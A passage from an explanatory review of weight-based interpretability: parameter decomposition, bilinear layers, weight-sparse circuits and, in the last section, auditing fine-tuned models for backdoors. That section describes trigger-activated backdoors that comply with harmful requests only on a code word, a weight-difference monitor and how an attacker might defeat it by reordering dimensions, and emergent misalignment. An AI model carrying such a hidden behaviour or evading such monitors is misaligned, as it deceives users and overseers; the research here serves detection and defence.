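A loss of 2.94 means the model typically gives the right next token about a fifth less probability than before. The loss is higher with the needed pieces alone than with random shares of the others added, so the supposedly unneeded pieces must still contribute something.

The adversary did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 25.3 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the decomposition clearly doesn't fully meet the third requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking whether anyone studying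 or editing the model would realistically make the harmful removals.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, the pieces raised the loss less for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. But transcoders are usually trained to imitate each layer's output, while the pieces are trained to preserve the model's final output. When the transcoders were trained for the final output too, the pieces lost their advantage. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the pieces.

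However, some of these transcoders, trained on undisturbed inputs to each layer, raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs included one another's errors. The increase in loss from the pieces barely changed. This is some evidence that the pieces do part of the original computation, while the transcoders had learned substitutes that work only under their training conditions.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability with an intruder test. A language model is given several passages in which a piece matters and one in which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. The pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, provided that the test ignored cases where a piece's importance was below 0.1. The method used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, by a somewhat different count, whether it had half or four times as many available as in the main experiment. Transcoders, by contrast,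 used nearly all the features they were given, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones.

### Attention across several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but the pieces of an attention matrix can extend over all the heads in a layer. Let c be a piece of the query matrix and d a piece of the key matrix. Together they add

(V_c · x_i)(U_cᵀ R U_d)(V_d · x_j)

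to a head's attention score between positions i and j. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, and each head has its own section of U_c and U_d. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so one can calculate it without running the model. To tell whether a pair usually raises or lowers attention, though, one also needs to know the usual signs of the other two factors, which come from data.

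In layer 1 (counting from 0), one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The calculation pointed to one query piece and one key piece whose middle factor, in that head and several others, is largest at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Studying only the best-known head would therefore have revealed just part of the mechanism.

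The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "and". This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, and different heads attend to it at different distances.

In a third, more selective mechanism, one query piece responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. It responds about as strongly in "he was excited" as in "there was a risk", but removing it has no effect in the first phrase and usually has one in the second. The query piece has an effect only when a matching key piece responds to a word earlier in the text. One such key piece responds to "it" and another mainly to "there" and "here". The match is crude, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

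### Predicting "her" and a closing bracket

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted "her", first with the adversary and then without it. They did the same for "his" after "The prince lost". In the last column, the adversary chooses how much of every other piece to leave in.

| Prediction | Adversary used in the search | Pieces | Probability with those pieces alone | Probability in the worst case |
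|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | yes | 150 | 100% | 44.3% |
| her | no | 6 | 89.5% | under 0.05% |
| his | yes | 160 | 100% | 38.3% |

The six pieces form two simple routes. One starts from "princess" and carries information about gender to the next position through attention in layer 3. The other starts from "lost" and makes object pronouns more likely. Removing one piece at the end of the first route from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". But the prediction fails in the worst case because the six pieces don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Many earlier methods for finding circuits search without an adversary, so they may have left out just as much.

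Even the larger sets don't fully explain the model's predictions. They make "her" or "his" practically certain, while the original model gives each word a much lower probability, because the search rewarded a high probability for the right word instead of a match with the model. Of the 150 pieces for "her", 95 also appear in the set for "his". When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model on the princess sentence with only the six pieces from a similar small set for "his", it predicted "his". The male pronoun may therefore be the model's default.

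After "< u , v", the model should predict ">", and it gives that symbol a probability of 54.7%. The search found 158 pieces with the adversary and 14 without it. Two MLP pieces largely determine which bracket the model chooses. Removing both lowers the probability of ">" to 4.6%, and much of the lost probability goes to other closing symbols. Attention carries information about the opening bracket forward in layers 1 and 2. These two steps partly depend on each other, because the information that arrives in layer 1 helps form a query for an opening bracket in layer 2.

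To check the first step, Bushnaq and colleagues removed from the original model every piece in the 158-piece set that writes the output of attention in layer 1. This lowered the probability of ">" to 1.5%. When they kept only the rest of the set, the probability stayed close to 100%. Someone who ran only the second test would have concluded that attention in layer 1 didn't matter.

These results are hard to extend to other sentences. The strengths of the links between pieces come from gradients on a single prompt, as in other attribution graphs, and do not describe the nonlinear steps in between. One could not use the graph to calculate the model's output.

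### Rewriting one piece by hand

If a piece has a single function, changing its output should change that function. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found several pieces in an MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. In one of these pieces, they kept V and replaced U with a vector that raises the logit of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

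Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA changed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but changed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. The manual edit needed no examples of the desired behaviour, though finding the piece to edit had required decomposing the model first. They also say that they picked a favourable case, because few pieces seemed to be involved in predicting emoticons.

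### How much data the pieces require

Each piece is a part of the weights, but the researchers found the pieces by running the model on text. The decomposition took 400,000 training steps, each using 64 passages of 512 tokens. The total was about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

Finding out which pieces a given input needs requires running the model again. The function that predicts causal importance is an eight-layer transformer that takes in the model's activations at all 24 matrices. Based on its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes. Using activations is reasonable, because whether a piece matters depends on which other pieces are active at the same time. But the account of what the model uses is then only as accurate as the predictions of a much larger network that nobody has interpreted.

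It may be possible to find useful pieces with less data. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits matrices into units that each have few incoming and outgoing connections, and one variant does this from the weights alone. However, these units meet a different standard from the four requirements, and testing which units the model uses for a task still requires running it.

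In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that weights alone cannot determine which of the many possible splits corresponds to what a model does. They tried adversarial decomposition on one matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, which links each piece to a feature of the activations.

| Model | Intruder test, adversarial | Intruder test, activation-based | Precision of edits, adversarial | Precision of edits, activation-based |
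|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Random guessing would score 20% on the intruder test. The last two columns show how well removing selected pieces changes a chosen feature without changing others, compared with removing random pieces. A score of 1 means the selected pieces did no better than random ones. On the two larger models, adversarial decomposition was no better than chance on either measure.

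This is a serious warning about scale, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Cao and colleagues applied a rival method to single matrices, and its inventors say it usually needs careful tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues' own method also drops two of the four requirements. Its pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output on real text, but they don't have to add up to the matrix or withstand arbitrary removals. They may be easier to interpret partly because they have fewer requirements to meet.

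### Whether stored knowledge has separate parts

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument might fail if their network stored each proposition separately in some hidden code. Rank-one pieces could be such a code, since each piece can involve every entry of a matrix and still be removed without the others.

The best evidence comes from *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026). Its method decomposes only what a model needs for a few chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large remainder, which greatly reduces the computation required. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside the embeddings. They chose the starts of two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as", which usually continues with "np", and "import pandas as", which usually continues with "pd".

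Some of the 248 pieces mattered only for the first line, some only for the second and some for both. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that line's completion and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped what the two pieces in a pair write. They tried this on only two pairs, and with both swapped, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is better evidence than the removal alone, because the decomposition's training did not reward pieces for being swappable.

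A transformer can therefore store at least some associations so that each can be deleted or changed individually. This counts against any general claim that networks trained by backpropagation have no separable contents, though Ramsey and colleagues limited their claim to networks of a certain kind. It does not amount to finding a belief, since "np" after "import numpy as" is a short memorised sequence, which Vigouroux and Sharkey call a relatively easy target.

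Separation was also incomplete. When the researchers decomposed the four-layer model for the same two lines, they found 77 pieces, of which 32 seemed to serve both. A larger test used CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. With about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition, they found 1,638 pieces that together predicted CSS fairly well and other languages badly. They could not delete the model's knowledge of CSS by removing all these pieces, because many also serve other kinds of text. Some were surprisingly specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

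The parts may also not be unique. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the full decomposition from different random starting points, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, both for the vectors that pieces read and for those they write. Untrained pieces scored 0.13, and ordinary transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81. Vigouroux and Sharkey found much closer agreement between two runs on the two lines of Python. For a whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally good decompositions. They call pieces that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toys. If several decompositions are equally good, a proposition could have its own piece in one and be spread over many pieces in another.

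Causal importance doesn't settle which of two beliefs a person used, such as Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train, if each belief has its own piece and either piece is enough for the conclusion. Marking the hotel piece as needed and the train piece as removable meets the third requirement, and so does the reverse. Marking both as needed would incur a larger penalty, so the method will tend to pick one, but none of the four requirements determines which. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that this redundancy could make a decomposition miss a mechanism altogether, and that no version of the method has solved the problem yet.

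## Networks built to have readable weights

Researchers can train networks to be easier to read from the start, instead of looking for readable parts in a finished network as parameter decomposition does. One approach removes the nonlinear function that makes an MLP layer hard to analyse. Another forces most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections.

### Layers that multiply

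Many current language models use gated MLP layers. Such a layer applies two matrices to its input, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function σ and multiplies the two together, unit by unit:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which leave out σ. Each unit then simply multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, (w · x)(v · x). With w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), for example, the unit computes

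(x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2²

This equals xᵀQx, where the matrix Q has an entry for each pair of inputs. The outer product of w and v is a matrix whose two rows are both (1, −1). Its off-diagonal entries contribute −x1x2 and +x1x2, which cancel, so replacing both entries with their average, 0, gives Q the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvectors of Q are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1. The unit therefore subtracts the square of the second input from the square of the first, which is hard to see from w and v because each mixes the two inputs.

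A different network could compute the same function with two units, x1·x1 and x2·x2, and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Its weights look different, but its Q is the same. Q also doesn't depend on the order of the units or on how a unit's scale is divided between w and v.

For a whole layer, one first chooses an output direction u, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5. Adding up the units' matrices, each multiplied by the unit's effect on u, gives a single Q. If its eigenvectors are e_i and its eigenvalues λ_i, then

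output along u = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

This formula is exact for every input, whereas a ReLU layer needs a different formula for each pattern of active units. Each eigenvector is an input pattern, and its eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of that pattern's effect. Because of the square, matching a pattern has the same effect as matching its negative.

### Patterns for handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on small images of handwritten digits and of clothing. They could display each eigenvector as an image without running the classifier. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. One negative eigenvector responds to an upward curve at the top right, which suggests that the digit isn't a 5. Only a small fraction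 of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. In the clothing classifier, the main eigenvectors detect edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs.

Two checks support these readings. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained classifiers were also similar, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

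Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on a task from a public challenge, in which a classifier answers "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The bilinear network they trained on it had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the target picture. This was a favourable test, because a squared term treats a picture and its negative alike. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which is not bilinear.

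In the most practical check, the team used the weights to predict mistakes. They calculated a faint pattern from an eigenvector for the digit 3 and added it to images of other digits. The pattern lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions did, and the classifier mistook more digits for 3s. In a classifier trained without added noise, some eigenvectors gave weight to pixels near the edge of the image, which fewer than 1% of the training images use. Patterns confined to those pixels also caused mistakes, a flaw that ordinary test images would seldom have revealed.

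### Negation in a language model

In a digit classifier, u is easy to choose because each output has a known meaning. Deep inside a language model, researchers first need to find meaningful directions, and Pearce and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders trained on about 150 million tokens. Their method therefore needs data to find the directions, even though it computes the eigenvectors for each direction from the weights.

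In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. Its strongest inputs are pairs that combine a feature for negation with a feature that promotes words such as "bad". Suppose the two features have strengths n and b. Their product is

n·b = ½((n + b)/√2)² − ½((n − b)/√2)²

so its matrix has eigenvalues ½ and −½. If only one of the features is active, the two terms cancel. The real feature has almost the same structure, with two outstanding eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. The corresponding eigenvectors alone gave values that had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

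Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, but simple structure seems to be common. In models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only the inputs on which the feature was active. This result depends partly on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder reconstructed the activations only slightly better. A correlation also doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on those two directions. Testing that would require an ablation.

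The formula covers one layer at a time. Feeding one bilinear layer into another produces terms that multiply four inputs together, and adding a third produces terms that multiply eight. These models still use softmax attention, which the eigenvectors don't describe. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) makes attention multilinear too, by replacing softmax with the product of two simpler attention patterns. The paper uses this to compare two whole transformers rather than to explain how either one works.

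Bilinear layers reduce capability only slightly. In small models trained on the same data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a common gated layer. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) also replaced softmax attention, in models with about 500 million parameters. These models needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. Given various uncertainties, Riggs estimates that the result is between 15% worse and 10% better than a standard transformer.

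### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept the usual nonlinear functions but restricted the number of connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

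To measure whether this helped, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. Among models with equal loss on ordinary code, circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones, which have few or no zero weights. Removing a circuit's units from the full model also made the model much worse at the task.

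The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes (units or places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer signals that there is a quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

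The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that matter here. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without task data.

The researchers are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied in detail. One determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The six main units have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

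Because the circuit averages over tokens, it should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. In ten tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate nested lists from flat ones. But if a nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should close it as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does fail on long nested lists.

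A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both in training and in use, partly because graphics chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists this as a challenge.

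### Small circuits that mislead

A small set of units may be able to do a task without being what the full model uses to do it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found four reasons to doubt that they were faithful to the full model.

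First, the search could find a circuit for a nonsensical task. In the sensible version of the task, the model should continue text such as "when leo went to the woods" with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori instead searched for a circuit that would give "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible version.

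A circuit could also leave out an important step. One head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still works because its remaining units respond almost only to names.

Units could also change meaning. One unit had positive activations for male names in the full model but negative activations for female names in the circuit.

The last problem was that circuits could fail where the model succeeds. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Choosing the gender opposite to the second name's also gives the right pronoun, but only when the two names differ in gender. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where they differ, then tested the circuits on sentences where both names have the same gender. The full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but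 many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that gave it a probability near zero, evidently because they had picked up the rule based on the second name.

Normalization may be one reason the search can succeed this way. Suppose ten units each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, while the rest of the model adds 100 in other directions. Normalization then reduces the right direction to a strength of about 0.1. If only one of the ten units remains and everything else is zero, normalization gives it a strength of 1, so it has more effect alone than all ten have in the full model. When Drori fixed the normalization factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger, but some still failed on the new sentences.

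These results don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues found, because Drori set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass stricter tests, such as replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts. Drori blames such weaknesses on the search for circuits, not on sparse training. The six-piece circuit for "her" supports this view, because it came from a dense model and had a similar weakness.

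### Describing one weight at a time

One way to avoid choosing tasks and searching for circuits is to ask when each weight matters on any text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for weights in MLP layers:

1. They set one weight to zero, run the model on a body of text and record how much the prediction changes at each token.
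2. They give a language model the passages that account for 90% of the total change. It writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what these places have in common, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. They test each function by restoring the weight only where the function says it matters, and then only where it says it doesn't.

Let Δ be the increase in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Recovery is the share of Δ that disappears in the first test, and inverse is the share that disappears in the second. The score is

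min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose Δ is 0.0010. Restoring the weight in the predicted places leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves the loss 0.0008 above normal, so inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. A function that picks half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

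A function might fit only the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the best one for each weight on new text. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new samples had to be reliably high:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
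| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights in a sample from each model. An earlier summary, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The dense models' scores depended much more on the choice of text than the sparse models' did, so most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared in the strictest test.

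Sparse models may have done better partly because they have fewer weights, so removing one tends to have a larger and more measurable effect. About a quarter of their most influential weights passed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better when weights with similar effects were compared, but the dense models had very few influential weights to compare, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none.

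The examples suggest that weights can be more specific than neurons. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights matter for different kinds of numbers, such as those with one digit or three. A neuron in Drori's model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its input weights raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on "thought" and "believed" so that the neuron doesn't also respond to them. The neuron's activation alone shows only the sum of these effects.

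Most nonzero weights still failed the strictest test. Some may matter under conditions that a short function of nearby tokens can't express. For one weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best function of the current token alone scored −0.98, but one that could also use the eight tokens before it scored 0.83. The choice of language model also changed the success rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though sparse models always had higher rates.

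Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of all the weights in these sparse models have explanations, because a weight of zero does nothing. This is true but not very informative, because everything the model does depends on the nonzero weights. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the others pass, over 99% of all the weights have an explanation.

A successful description also covers only when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight does in those cases. The procedure derives the description entirely from running the model with and without the weight, and never uses the weight's value.

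### From designed networks to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense models share the same basic mechanisms. The two kinds of model have difficulty predicting largely the same tokens, and the overlap is about as large as between two dense models trained from different starting points. This is weak evidence, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method. The mistake on long nested lists is better evidence, because Gao and colleagues predicted it from a sparse circuit and found that dense models of similar ability make it too. Even so, a dense model could lose track of brackets in a long list without averaging them as the sparse circuit does.

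For a more direct comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a smaller effect. These experiments show that the dense model has a direction that controls the choice of quotation mark, but they don't show that it computes this direction with the same few connections as the sparse model, especially since the training had rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one.

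Pruning a model after training doesn't necessarily have the same benefit as training it to be sparse. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular but did not make its circuits smaller. In four pruned versions, equally faithful circuits contained a share of the model's nodes that was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than in the unpruned model, so the number of zero weights is a poor guide to how simple a network's computation is.

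Bilinear layers are closer to what current models already use, because a gated layer differs from them only in the function σ. An existing model can be converted to use them, although the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states that obtaining a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually making σ linear over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with σ unchanged. One could then apply the eigenvector method to the converted model's MLP layers, but the small increase in loss doesn't establish that these layers still work as they did before. Using the results to explain the original TinyLlama would require checking them against it, for example by removing the same directions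 from both models and comparing which predictions change.

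## Fine-tuned and backdoored models

Comparing a converted model with its original can also reveal undisclosed changes. Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An attacker can use the same process to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Such a model might refuse harmful requests in every test but comply when a request includes a certain code word.

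A tester is unlikely to guess the code word that triggers the behaviour. There are nearly 12 million strings of five lower-case letters alone, and the tester doesn't know how long the code word is. But the behaviour must be in the weights, because fine-tuning changes nothing else. Auditors therefore hope to find signs of it there without guessing the code word.

### What fine-tuning changed

An auditor who also has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned one. For each matrix, this gives

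ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

As with attention heads, singular value decomposition splits this difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one piece, as in parameter decomposition, but here the vectors v all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the vectors u. The strengths σ are ordered from largest to smallest. These conditions determine the pieces (unless two strengths are equal), so finding them requires no data.

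For example, suppose that ΔW has the rows (2.64, 1.48) and (3.02, 2.64). Its first piece has a strength of 5, with v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and its second has a strength of only 0.5. Fine-tuning changes the output by (3, 4) on the input (0.8, 0.6), but only by (0.4, −0.3) on the input (0.6, −0.8), which has the same length. The decomposition makes this tenfold difference easier to see than the entries of ΔW do.

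*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a simple reason why a planted behaviour might stand out in this way. When a matrix is trained on a single input v, each step of gradient descent adds a matrix of the form g vᵀ, where g depends on the error. After any number of steps, the total change is (g₁ + g₂ + …)vᵀ, a single piece. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, but a trigger that recurs in many of them may still leave a strong direction.

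### Monitoring the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan turned this idea into a monitor:

1. In each layer, they decompose the changes to the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention heads and one in the MLP layer. They keep the 20 strongest directions u from each.
2. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction.
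3. They flag a new input if the similarity at any token falls outside the recorded range, which they then widen to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next ordinary one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, or 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations.

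The tests covered backdoored models and models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. For the unlearned models, the monitor was supposed to flag questions about that topic.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger, all weights trained | 100% | 0.56% |
| Two triggers needed together, all weights trained | 100% | 0.59% |
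| Several triggers, all weights trained | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Several triggers, LoRA | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| One trigger, reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The paper's summary reports detection rates of 93% to 100% for backdoors, but this range excludes the LoRA model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the monitor did badly on this model because some of the triggers, such as "2024", are common in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with unusual triggers, the rate rose only to 69.7%. The quality of the attacker's training also matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, poor training data made the backdoored models somewhat incoherent, and the monitor caught just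 56% of attacks that needed two triggers.

Only the first step of the method uses weights. The monitor checks activations, so it can't detect a trigger until someone uses it. Unlike methods based purely on activations, though, the method needs no examples of the attack. On one poisoned model, a standard analysis of activations separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when it had 313 examples with the trigger, but not when it had ten. A single direction from the weights of layer 4 separated them without any examples.

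The same directions can also show what a developer emphasised in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three public models on a million conversations and had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emojis, while OLMo had one and Llama 3.1 had two. When prompts invited emojis, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. However, the directions can miss topics in the training data. About 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples concerned politics, but none of its directions did.

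Subtracting the weights works only if the two models' dimensions line up. An attacker could reorder the hidden dimensions, which would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but make ΔW useless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that ΔW would then be suspiciously large.

### Adding and subtracting weight changes

One can also treat all of a model's weight changes together as one long vector, and use it to test whether training is giving the model an unwanted trait. The auditor fine-tunes one copy of the base model on answers that show the trait and another on answers that show its opposite. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of these copies, the vector for the trait is

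w = θ₊ − θ₋

The test is the cosine similarity between w and the weight change from the training run in question.

Subtracting the kind copy's weight change from the malicious copy's removes what the two have in common. Suppose a weight change consists of two numbers, one for writing style and one for malice. The malicious copy changes by (3, 2) and the kind one by (3, −2), so the difference, w, is (0, 4). A harmful training run then changes the model by (1, 2), and a harmless one changes it by (3, 0). Their cosine similarities to the malicious copy's change are 0.87 and 0.83, which hardly separates them, but their similarities to w are 0.89 and 0.

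Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Apart from a few odd cases, the weight changes from training on such examples could be distinguished from those of control runs by their similarity to a vector for "evil". This didn't require finding any input on which the models misbehaved. Adding such vectors to a model's weights can also strengthen or weaken a trait, such as a tendency to agree with the user, and often works on a wider range of questions than adding a direction to the activations. That wider effect is some evidence that the vectors capture the trait itself and not just the style of the examples.

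The result is still one number for a trait the auditor had already thought of, and the vector comes from bad behaviour that people already know how to demonstrate. The vector could also reflect accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the apparent ease of reversing emergent misalignment came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. It found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the misalignment, but it did not test weight vectors.

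### Models that describe their own changes

Diff Interpretation Tuning describes a change to a model's weights in words instead of giving it a score. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small LoRA changes to a language model. Each one made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the message began with a specific three-digit code. They then trained one more adapter (a small addition to the weights) on 4,660 of these changes. This adapter is meant to make a changed model name its hidden topic when asked what topic it was trained on.

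They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 changes. A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ask the changed model directly | 1.21 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 questions with the trigger | 4.73 |
| Ask with the adapter attached, without the trigger | 4.76 |

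The adapter did about as well without the trigger as ordinary questioning did with it. It also worked on a kind of trigger it hadn't been trained on, an invisible character, scoring 4.66. It did worse when fine-tuning had changed all of Qwen3-4B's weights instead of just adding a LoRA (2.75), but it scored 4.58 in the same test on Gemma3-4B. An adapter trained on hidden topics was almost useless for models fine-tuned on news stories, scoring 1.25, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained for that task.

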